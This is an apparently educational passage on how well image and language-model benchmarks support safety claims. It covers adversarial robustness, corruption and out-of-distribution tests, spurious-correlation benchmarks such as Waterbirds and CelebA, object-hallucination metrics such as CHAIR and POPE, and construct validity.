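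Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to do. Some must make changes that nobody can detect. Others, such as someone streaming a pirated boxing match, must preserve the content. Someone wearing a mask at a face scanner only has to avoid looking suspicious, and can start from any face. Other attackers need an input with some particular content, such as any picture of a cat, and some can submit anything. The researchers ask anyone who claims to improve security to name a plausible attacker and test against what that attacker could do.

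Defenders of the small-change test reply that it was always meant as a simple case to solve first. A filter that an invisible change can fool will also fail against a pirate who is free to make visible ones, so passing the test is necessary for security but far from sufficient. The test also defines success precisely, which lets researchers compare methods. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that robustness is worth measuring even without an attacker, because it reveals a large difference between how people and networks recognise things.

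The reply justifies the test as science better than it justifies claims about security. Athalye and colleagues note that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection under other measures of distance, so there is little reason to expect it to help against cropping. A good score is evidence that a network resists small pixel changes, but a claim that a copyright filter is secure requires tests on cropped and refilmed video.

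### A decade of attacks and language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the problem remains largely unsolved for image classifiers after ten years, even though they had a fixed task, a clear limit and an obvious measure of failure, and that language models have none of these advantages. Nicholas Carlini, one of the three researchers who broke the 2018 defences, is a co-author.

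An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the network mislabels the image, such as by calling a cat a dog, whereas an attack on a language model succeeds if the answer is harmful, and people disagree about what that means. Researchers often leave the decision to another language model, which makes mistakes and can also be fooled. There is also no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on changes to each pixel, because any text might get a harmful answer. If the weights are public, an attacker can also retrain the model, which researchers never allowed in the image test because it would make the attack trivial.

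Strong attacks on language models are also harder to find. PGD works because pixel values can be changed slightly, but a word can only be swapped for another word. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which attacks written by hand did better than automatic searches. That makes it difficult to run anything like AutoAttack on a language model, and a defence that survives a weak attack may be no better than the defences of 2018. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

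Unlearning becomes harder to define too, because what a language model has to forget may be a whole subject scattered over thousands of documents.

The paper also considers counterarguments. Progress may be slower simply because researchers have moved from a toy problem to the real one. Newer models are also harder to attack than older ones, and layers of filters reduce how often an attack succeeds. Rando and colleagues accept much of this, but they think security against the worst case has barely improved, even if models fail less often on average. They recommend that scientific work concentrate on small, well-defined problems, and that demonstrations of attacks on real products be judged separately, by the harm they expose.

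Competent researchers often overestimated their own defences for image models, even though those defences were easy to measure. This is a good reason to be cautious about similar claims for language models, where measurement is hard, although it doesn't show that defending them is impossible.

### Snow, blur and noise

Most damaged images were not altered by an attacker. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with simulated damage. It has 15 main kinds of corruption, including random noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Applying every kind at every level to the 10,000 original test images gives 750,000 images. Researchers train a network on the ordinary training set, test it on all of these and report the average accuracy or error.

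A network trained to resist adversarial attacks won't necessarily handle images altered by bad weather. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced AugMix, a training method that blends altered copies of each picture, and compared it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C. An ordinarily trained wide network had an average error of 26.9%. Adversarial training reduced this only to 26.2%, while AugMix reduced it to 11.2%.

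The result is meaningful only if the network wasn't trained on the same corruptions. AugMix therefore leaves out alterations that closely resemble those in the test. If a network is trained with artificial snow, a good score on snow measures only ordinary accuracy on a slightly larger dataset.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. A network with 90% accuracy on 14 kinds of corruption and 30% on the last has an average of 86%. If the last kind is motion blur, the network is a poor choice for a moving camera, so a paper should give all 15 results. A good score is evidence that accuracy holds up under these simulated kinds of damage, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, which a filter applied to a flat thumbnail can't reproduce. Accuracy falls even on new photographs that are undamaged.

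### Training on CIFAR-10 and testing on SVHN

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigns every image to one of ten classes. A damaged picture of a frog still belongs to one of those classes, but a picture of a house number does not. The classifier will label it anyway, and may do so with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising such inputs so that a system can reject them or refer them to a person. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for this task, defines an unfamiliar image as one whose true class is absent from the training classes.

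The usual test starts with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The researcher chooses a score that should be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. The simplest is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label. The researcher calculates this score for the test images of CIFAR-10, which are familiar, and SVHN, which are unfamiliar, and measures how well it separates the two sets. The researcher must not use any SVHN images to train the classifier or choose settings. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) therefore uses non-overlapping sets of unfamiliar images for training, choosing settings and testing.

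The common measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image has a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose four images of house numbers have scores of 0.92, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, and four CIFAR-10 images have the scores below.

| CIFAR-10 image | Score | House numbers with a lower score |
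|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.99 | 4 |
| Ship | 0.95 | 4 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 3 |
| Cat | 0.60 | 2 |

The familiar image has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a system in use needs one. In the example, a threshold low enough to accept the cat also accepts two of the four house numbers. Many papers therefore also report the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

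Even that figure doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar images are. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar images and rejects 80% of unfamiliar ones, and one input in a thousand is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 inputs, it correctly rejects 80 of the 100 unfamiliar images and wrongly rejects 4,995 familiar ones. More than 98% of its rejections are wrong, and the people who have to check them may soon stop doing so.

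### Models that found house numbers more probable than their own training data

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that a generative model can give unfamiliar images higher probabilities than images like those it was trained on, the opposite of what one would expect. The experiment used Glow, a generative model whose probabilities can be calculated exactly, trained on CIFAR-10. Glow needed about 3.46 bits per pixel value for CIFAR-10's test images and only 2.39 for SVHN's images of house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher probability. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical SVHN image was about 2³³⁰⁰ times as probable as a typical CIFAR-10 image. A detector that rejected improbable images would therefore have rejected CIFAR-10 images and accepted those from SVHN.

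Part of the explanation is that SVHN's pixel values have a similar average to CIFAR-10's but vary less. If a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is fitted to some data, new data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 will lie closer to the peak. Its average log-probability will therefore be higher than the original data's by ½ × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 per value. With 3,072 independent values, the difference adds up to 1,152.

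Nalisnick and colleagues proved that something similar must happen with a simplified version of Glow, whatever its weights. They concluded that the models they tested had learned low-level statistics, such as how smoothly colours change, more than what the pictures show. They did not call this a defect, because high probability in thousands of dimensions may be the wrong thing to measure. Under a bell curve in that many dimensions, for example, the most probable picture is the average, a featureless blur that random sampling would almost never produce.

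Serrà and colleagues offered a related explanation in 2019, arguing that almost any model gives simple pictures a high probability because they are easy to compress. They proposed a detector that compares a model's probability with the picture's size after ordinary compression, to show how much of the probability comes from simplicity. The choice of test images probably matters too. Xiao and colleagues found that SVHN's official test set is simpler than its training set, so using it may make the effect look somewhat larger.

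These results mean that a low probability alone doesn't show that a system recognises unfamiliar input. Generative models could still work as detectors, and Nalisnick and colleagues mention other scores and training methods that worked.

### Near and far test sets

*OpenOOD* calls CIFAR-100 a near set because it differs from CIFAR-10 only in its classes. It calls collections like SVHN far sets because they differ in style as well as content. According to *OpenOOD v1.5*, most datasets in earlier papers were far sets, so those papers largely tested the easier task.

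The ranking of methods can depend on whether a paper tests them on near or far sets. On ImageNet, *OpenOOD v1.5* reports an AUROC of about 0.76 on near sets for the plain largest-probability score and about 0.72 for ViM, a more elaborate method. On far sets, ViM leads by about 0.93 to 0.85. ViM also measures how far an image's features stray from the directions common in the training data, which probably helps with pictures in a strange style and does little for a new animal photographed in the usual way.

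Some researchers make a near set by splitting one dataset, for instance by training on six of CIFAR-10's classes and treating the other four as unfamiliar. The familiar and unfamiliar pictures then match closely in style, but each group has few classes, and *OpenOOD v1.5* describes this kind of split as less representative of real use.

Test sets can also contain the classes they are supposed to lack. Tiny ImageNet, a popular near set of shrunken ImageNet pictures, includes cats and dogs, so *OpenOOD* removes more than a thousand of its pictures. Places is harder to clean because a photograph labelled "street" may also show an unlabelled car.

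Suppose 5% of the supposedly unfamiliar images show CIFAR-10 classes. A perfect detector would treat these as familiar, so it would rank them as less familiar than the other familiar images only half the time. Its AUROC would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. A detector that rejected every picture from a different camera, even those of cats, would score 1.0. The test would then rank the worse detector higher, and differences between methods above 0.975 would be meaningless or misleading.

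A high AUROC on SVHN is evidence that a method can tell house numbers from CIFAR-10's photographs. Equally good results on CIFAR-100 are evidence that it can also detect new classes of object in similar pictures. For a system that sorts photographs of skin conditions, the useful near set is photographs of conditions missing from its training data, with the system tested at the threshold the clinic will use.

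## Testing for shortcuts, unequal errors and invented objects

A classifier can also fail on clear photographs of familiar things if it has learned a shortcut, a clue that often accompanies the right answer without being part of it. For example, a network that has mostly seen camels in deserts may recognise the sand instead of the camel. An ordinary test set rarely reveals this, because the clue and the answer usually appear together there too. Researchers use CelebA, Places and COCO to examine cases where they don't. They also use CelebA and COCO to check whether a model treats men and women differently, and COCO to check whether it names objects that aren't in the picture.

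### Blond men and waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) set up the two most common image tests for shortcuts. In one, a network classifies whether the person in a CelebA picture has blond hair. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men have blond hair, so a network can do well by identifying gender first. The smallest of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.9%.

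The other test uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from Places. In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, have an ocean or lake behind them, and about 95% of landbirds have a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

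The average accuracy hardly changes if a model fails on a group as small as the blond men. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / images in g)

Suppose a network gives the following answers on CelebA's test set. The answers are invented, but the group sizes are calculated from the counts in *SAGE* (2026).

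| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 9,767 | 9,315 | 95.4% |
| Men, not blond | 7,535 | 7,460 | 99.0% |
| Women, blond | 2,480 | 2,108 | 85.0% |
| Men, blond | 180 | 81 | 45.0% |
| All | 19,962 | 18,964 | 95.0% |

The average is 95.0%, although the network gets more than half of the blond men wrong. The average would only fall to 94.6% if it got all of them wrong, or rise to 95.5% if it got them all right. A program that answered "not blond" for every man would be right about 97.7% of the men.

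Real networks behave much like this one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, and its accuracy on CelebA was 94.9% on average but 47.8% on the group where it did worst. On Waterbirds, the figures were 97.0% and 63.7%. The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land count for only about 1% of that average.

The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so each picture changes a model's accuracy on that group by more than half a point. A worst-group accuracy of 89% has a margin of error of about ±4.6 points, so a lead of a point or two over another method is weak evidence that the method is better.

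### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training reduces the average loss, and a network can make that very small without learning much about blond men. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) tries to reduce the loss of the worst group instead:

min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g)

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the maximum is over groups of images instead of alterations to one image. In the version by Sagawa and colleagues, the program keeps a number for each group, called its importance here, and repeats four steps:

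1. Pick a group at random and draw a training image from it.
2. Calculate the network's loss on the image.
3. Multiply the group's importance by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the importances so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss, in proportion to the group's importance.

With four groups, each importance starts at 0.25. Suppose η is 0.1 and the first image shows a blond man and has a loss of 2.0. His group's importance rises to 0.25 × e^0.2 = 0.305. Rescaling then brings it to 0.289 and lowers the other three to 0.237. As long as the network keeps making mistakes on blond men, their pictures have a growing effect on its weights.

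With the usual settings, group DRO and ordinary training had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 41.1%. The network had memorised nearly all the training images, including the blond men, so every group's loss was close to zero and group DRO had no high-loss group to emphasise. Group DRO helped once Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation, either by using much stronger weight decay or by stopping training after one epoch. With strong weight decay, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training.

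After a wider search for settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.8% to 88.9%, but average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. On the test set, that means about 74 fewer mistakes on blond men and more than 450 extra on everyone else. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the mistakes do and who is harmed.

### Simpler methods that do about as well

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) discarded training images until every group was the size of the smallest. This left about 5,500 of the 162,770 images in CelebA and 224 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 85.6% on CelebA and 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.9% and 87.1% in their own runs of group DRO. These differences were within the variation between runs, and training on the smaller sets was about seven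 times as fast.

They also got 79.7% on CelebA from ordinary training, far above the 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Unequal tuning may therefore explain much of the advantage that researchers claim for their methods over ordinary training.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often learn the right features but give the shortcut too much weight. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test pictures but 94% when the birds were on plain grey, which shows that the network could recognise the birds but mismatched backgrounds misled it.

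Their remedy is to train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. For CelebA, about 730 validation images are enough. They repeat the fitting ten times with different random selections and average the results. This takes little computation, because the rest of the network stays the same.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer method called POTER. The method gives more weight to training images whose features more closely resemble those of validation images from the rare groups.

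| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Drawing equally from each group | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Discarding images until groups are equal | – | 89.1% | – | 85.6% | Idrissi and colleagues |
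| Retraining the last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| POTER | 92.7% | 90.9% | 91.2% | 90.4% | Jo and colleagues |

Results on these two tests have improved very little in the seven years since 2019. However, POTER has a clear advantage when some training labels are wrong. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels at random, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 66.9% on CelebA, while POTER still reached 89.4% and 87.6%. Mislabelled images tend to have a high loss, so a method that focuses on high losses can end up focusing on the errors. POTER avoids this but needs a validation set with correct labels.

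### What a good worst-group score covers

All these methods need somebody to name the shortcut in advance and label it, at least in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four tests (two of them on text), fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method. The labels don't have to be perfect, though. Sagawa and colleagues replaced CelebA's gender label with "wearing lipstick", added four irrelevant attributes and still got 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original groups.

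Many of the methods also need some exceptions in the training data. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), their assumptions fail on Waterbirds if no training bird has the "wrong" background. Retraining the last layer can still work if the validation set contains the exceptions. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined this method, including on medical data, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that the resulting networks were still susceptible to shortcuts.

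A worst-group score also applies only to the groups as they appear in the test set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a test that changed the mix of species within Waterbirds' rare groups. Worst-group accuracy fell substantially for most methods, although the groups kept the same names.

Rankings of methods carry over poorly from one shortcut test to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and even the rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

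They suggest choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most like one's own data. To measure likeness, they train one network normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare how well each explains the worst group's labels:

K = log (probability of the labels under the reweighted network / probability under the ordinary network)

A high K means that the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. CelebA has a K of 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and NICO++ −0.47. Choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, but it never beat the next-best way of choosing by much more than a point. There is a stronger case for further testing of any method that does well only on Waterbirds.

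Models that learned from captioned web pictures may not take the same shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on hair colour doesn't fall for CelebA's rare group. But on Waterbirds, every vision-language model tested in *SpurLens* (2025) was less accurate when the background didn't match the bird. None of these models, which accept both pictures and text, had trained on Waterbirds' skewed training set. Some of the errors could occur because the pasted birds look artificial, so photographs of real birds in unusual places would be a better test.

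### Gender associations in COCO

A model can also exaggerate the associations in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this for the objects that appear with men and women in COCO. The bias of an object is the share of its pictures with men, out of those with either men or women:

bias = (pictures with the object and a man) / (pictures with the object and a man or a woman)

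Researchers calculated the share of training pictures containing a given object that showed a man. They then trained a model to label the objects and the person's gender, and calculated the same share from its answers on new pictures. If 70% of the training pictures with a keyboard show a man and the model reports a man in 80% of the new ones, it has amplified the bias by 0.10.

In COCO itself, 86.6% of the objects appeared more often with men than with women. The model amplified the bias for about two thirds of them. The average increase was 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, rising to 0.081 for objects whose bias was already above 0.7. For keyboards and computer mice, it was more than 0.10. One likely reason is that a model trained for average accuracy does best by guessing "man" when the person next to a keyboard is hard to see, much as it gains by answering "not blond" for men.

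Amplification doesn't measure how many people a model gets wrong. If a model labels ten men as women and ten women as men, the predicted share of men stays the same and the amplification is zero, despite 20 mistakes. A model with no amplification also still reproduces the imbalance in COCO. A fair comparison therefore also needs the error rates for men and women and the true share of men in the new pictures, which may differ slightly from the share in the training set.

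### What CelebA's "male" and "attractive" labels can support

Suppose a smile detector is right for 94% of the CelebA test pictures labelled male and 90% of the others. With thousands of pictures in each group, the difference is too large to be chance. The pictures are all of celebrities, and a labelling company assigned the male label by appearance. The difference can be used to compare two ways of training the detector, but it isn't evidence about groups that CelebA doesn't label or about error rates among a product's users.

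Bell and colleagues think CelebA shouldn't be used as a benchmark. They object that its hair-colour test sorts people into two genders based on an outsider's judgement, which reinforces views that can harm people who don't fit them. Waterbirds tests for the same kind of failure without labelling people. Without CelebA, researchers would lose some information, because the two tests rank methods differently and Waterbirds is artificial, but they don't need CelebA to show that a method can reduce reliance on a shortcut.

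Wrong gender labels especially affect the rarest group, "blond men". Wu and colleagues found that 4.2% of the "male" labels they checked were wrong, which would be about 2,900 pictures in the training set. If 24% of those show blond women, the same share as among the other women, then about 690 of the 1,387 "blond men" are women. This estimate is rough, because people with wrong labels may have unusual hair or faces. But a network that judges hair colour by gender would get blond women right, so such errors would inflate its accuracy on "blond men". Checking the 180 test pictures in this group by eye takes less than an hour and is worth doing before reporting a worst-group accuracy.

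The "attractive" label supports even weaker conclusions, because attractiveness is a matter of opinion, and two people checking the same pictures often disagreed. An accuracy of 80% means that a model's output matches the labelling company's opinion for 80% of the pictures.

Equal accuracy for men and women wouldn't make such a model fair. If the company had labeled 60% of the women and 30% of the men attractive, a model that reproduced every label would be 100% accurate for both groups but would still label women attractive at twice the rate of men. Researchers can use the label to test whether a training method reduces a known association, but not to claim that a system treats people fairly. To make a claim about people, they need pictures of subjects who agreed to the use and described themselves, as in FHIBE.

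### Counting invented objects in captions

Vision-language models sometimes mention things that aren't in a picture, an error known as object hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR, which compares a model's captions with COCO's labels. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = (invented objects mentioned) / (all objects mentioned)

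CHAIRₛ = (captions with an invented object) / (all captions)

A researcher typically takes 500 random pictures from COCO's 2014 validation set and asks the model to describe each in detail. A program finds the object names in each description, matches them to COCO's 80 categories and checks whether the picture contains them. An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it or if any of the five human captions mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the program wrongly counted real objects as invented when it used only one of these sources.

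Suppose a model describes a photograph of a man in a hat with a dog and a parked car as "a man in a hat walking his dog past a car and a bicycle". The program counts four objects, a person, a dog, a car and a bicycle, of which the bicycle is invented. It ignores the hat, which isn't one of the 80 categories. If a second caption mentions six objects, all present in its photograph, CHAIRᵢ is 1/10, or 10%, and CHAIRₛ is 1/2, or 50%. Because the two figures can differ this much, researchers have to specify which they report.

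A model can improve both figures by describing less of each picture. If its output were "a person" for every picture with people in it, the captions would contain no invented objects but would be useless as descriptions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends also reporting recall, the share of the real objects that the captions mention. The results also depend on the wording of the request and the limit on the length of the answer, which is often 512 tokens.

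Neither version of CHAIR detects a wrong colour, a wrong number of dogs or an invented hat. With 500 pictures, a CHAIRₛ of 50% has a margin of error of about ±4.4 points.

### Asking about one object at a time

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li et al., 2023) introduced POPE, a test designed to depend less on the wording of the request and the length of the caption. The model must answer yes or no to questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The test uses 500 COCO pictures, each with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

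POPE uses three methods to choose the absent objects, with 3,000 questions for each. Random questions can be about any category. Popular questions are about objects that are common in COCO. Adversarial questions are about objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, such as a mouse when the picture shows a keyboard. A model that guesses from the rest of the scene will fail these, much as a network that relies on the background fails on Waterbirds.

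Always answering "yes" gives an accuracy of 50%, because half the correct answers are "yes". The same model would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Many papers combine these in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this model it is 0.67, which looks better than 50% although the model doesn't use the picture. Li and colleagues also report how often a model answers "yes", which reveals the habit. Accuracy also depends on the balance of questions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a similar test on another dataset, Pascal VOC, with one present and three absent objects per picture. A model that always answered "no" would be 75% accurate on that test.

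POPE scores are comparable only between models with similar training. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on about 160,000 yes-or-no questions about COCO pictures and then tested on POPE. Training like this covers both POPE's question format and its 80 object categories, so a higher score doesn't show that a model will invent fewer objects in a free description of a holiday photograph.

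### How corrected labels changed the results

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, so a model can be marked wrong for correctly answering "yes" when an object's label is missing. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE's pictures and scored several models again. The share of wrong labels differed between the subsets of questions, and correcting the labels noticeably changed the models' ranking. As on ImageNet, models get credit for repeating a wrong label, so a few wrong labels can reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

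The corrected version also drops questions that have no clear answer. *SpecLook* (2026) reports that 2,774 of the 3,000 random questions remain, along with 2,727 of the popular ones and 2,684 of the adversarial ones. The adversarial set probably loses the most because its questions ask about objects that fit the scene, which are more likely to be there, even if they are half hidden or in the background.

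SpecLook, a recent system, answers some questions after a single look at the picture and examines others more closely. Under the original labels, 234 of its single-look answers counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were to questions with no clear answer, and 56 were still wrong. With the corrections, 98.0% of the single-look answers were correct, though these were questions the system had classified as safe to answer quickly.

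On the adversarial questions, SpecLook led a rival method by 1.3 points with the original labels and by 1.6 or 1.8 points with the corrected ones, depending on which model it was combined with. SpecLook stayed ahead in this case, but the corrected set leaves out 316 of the original adversarial questions, more than a tenth of the total. A lead of a point or two on the original labels alone is therefore weak evidence that one current method invents fewer objects than another.

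## What these scores can support in a claim about safety

A score on a standard dataset measures a model's performance on a particular set of images. A safety claim is about what will happen to people when somebody uses the system, so basing it on the score requires several assumptions, which are easy to make without noticing.

### From a score to a claim

The first step is to state the claim in full, naming the harm, the system and the conditions of use. The second is to describe what the model receives in the test, what it has to produce and what counts as success. The third is to list everything that must be true for the score to be relevant to the harm. The last is to look for evidence on each item and, where there is none, either run the missing test or narrow the claim.

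*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, similarly advises authors to state the intended interpretation, the population, the testing protocol and the decision that the score will inform. The decision matters because evidence good enough for choosing which of two methods to study next may be far too weak to justify installing either.

Bad scores are often easier to interpret than good ones. An attack that defeats a defence on CIFAR-10 disproves the general claim that the defence stops such attacks, but if the attack fails, every item on the list still needs checking.

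### A claim about deletion requests

Suppose a company whose app estimates people's ages from photographs cites its unlearning method's good results on CIFAR-10 as evidence that it honours deletion requests. The harm would be that, after a person asks for their pictures to be removed, someone can still find out from the model that those pictures were in its training data. The system includes every copy of the model, and deletion requests arrive one at a time for years.

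In the usual CIFAR-10 test, a researcher removes the influence of a few thousand random images from a ResNet-18 at once, then runs a membership inference attack on the resulting model.

| What must hold | Support from the CIFAR-10 score | Where to get better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company finds all the person's pictures, including near-copies | None, because the researcher chooses the forget set | A search of the company's own data |
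| The method can remove all the pictures of one person | None, because CIFAR-10 has no classes of people | A test on faces grouped by identity |
| The method works on the company's network and data | Weak, because methods often do worse on a new dataset | A comparison with at least one model retrained on the company's data |
| Real attackers do no better than the test's attack | Depends on the attack | A separate attack for each image |
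| The method still works after hundreds of requests | None, if the test removes images only once | A long series of removals |
| No old copy of the model stays in use | None | A check of backups and of models derived from the original |

Scores per image can also understate the risk to a person. Suppose the method fails on 1% of forgotten images and each person has 20 pictures in the data, as in CelebA. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of a person's pictures remains detectable is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

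The score supports the claim that the method removed random images from a small network well enough to withstand a particular attack. That is a good reason to try it on the company's own data. If the company can afford to retrain its model without the pictures, retraining is the better option. It would then only have to check that it found all the pictures and replaced all the old copies of the model.

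### A claim about a camera system

A claim that a camera system is safe needs to specify the harm, the system and the conditions. If the camera watches the floor around an industrial robot and has to stop the robot when somebody walks in, the harm is an injury to a person the system missed. The system consists of the lens, the detector, its confidence threshold and the brake, and the conditions include night shifts, dust and workers half hidden behind pallets.

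A robust accuracy of 73.7% on CIFAR-10, as good as the best on RobustBench, would not be enough on its own to show that the detector is safe. The test measures how well the detector's network resists tiny changes to the pixels of thumbnails, and none of CIFAR-10's ten labels is "person".

The score is relevant to the harm only if small, deliberate changes to pixels are a likely reason for the robot to miss people. An attacker who can alter the camera's signal does not need small changes, because they can replace it with a picture of an empty floor. Dust and darkness are more likely causes, and adversarial training hardly reduced errors on pictures with simulated damage. The network's ability to name the object in a thumbnail would also have to carry over to noticing a person in a video. Robust accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although missing a person is far worse than stopping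 the robot unnecessarily.

Staged trials would be much better evidence. With the robot switched off, people walk into the area in each of the listed conditions, and an engineer counts how often the system misses them. If it misses nobody in n independent trials, the true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 trials without a miss only show that the rate is below 1%. If people enter 50 times a day, a 1% rate would mean a miss every two days on average. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. An independent second safeguard, such as a light barrier that cuts the power, may cost less than running that many trials.

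### Construct validity

Both claims fail largely because the score measures something other than what the claim is about, a problem known as a lack of construct validity. A construct is the property that a score is meant to reflect. Forgetting and robustness are constructs because they can only be tested indirectly.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a test of whether language models decline harmful requests, starts with the more basic requirement that the property a test is meant to measure exists and causes the answers behind the score. Robustness may not meet this requirement as a single property, because training that helps models against attacks hardly helps them against blur or snow.

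*EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes several kinds of evidence for validity. Content validity is about coverage. The "airplane" class in CIFAR-10 contains many stealth bombers, so it covers the planes at a civilian airport badly. Convergent evidence means that tests of the same thing agree. The rankings of methods on Waterbirds and CelebA agree only mildly. Discriminant evidence means that the score doesn't simply follow some other property, such as general accuracy. Predictive evidence means that the score predicts behaviour in use. Getting the same score every time is necessary for validity but not enough, because a test can leave out the same important pictures every time.

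Many benchmarks come with little such evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half either used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none, and slightly less than half offered no argument or data for their validity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed about 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% based their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

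*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often rank models differently. Benchmarks with similar formats sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. Few of these benchmarks have been validated, so a disagreement between two of them doesn't show which is wrong. These findings come from reviews of AI benchmarks in general or of language tests, so they may be different for image datasets.

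### Whether a finite dataset can measure a general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure a general ability such as "visual understanding". The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

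A general ability applies to an unlimited range of situations, while a dataset is finite, so someone has to choose what it includes. A dataset might represent the whole range if that choice followed a theory of what the ability consists of, but Raji and colleagues find that it mostly follows convenience. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, which linguists had built for another purpose. GLUE, a well-known set of language tests, drew its tasks from 30 proposals collected in an informal survey of its creators' colleagues.

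The pictures also overrepresent some countries. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis that traced 45% of the images in ImageNet's 2011 version to the United States, 1% to China and 1.2% to India. Another study found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices. A larger dataset would still show only a selection of the world.

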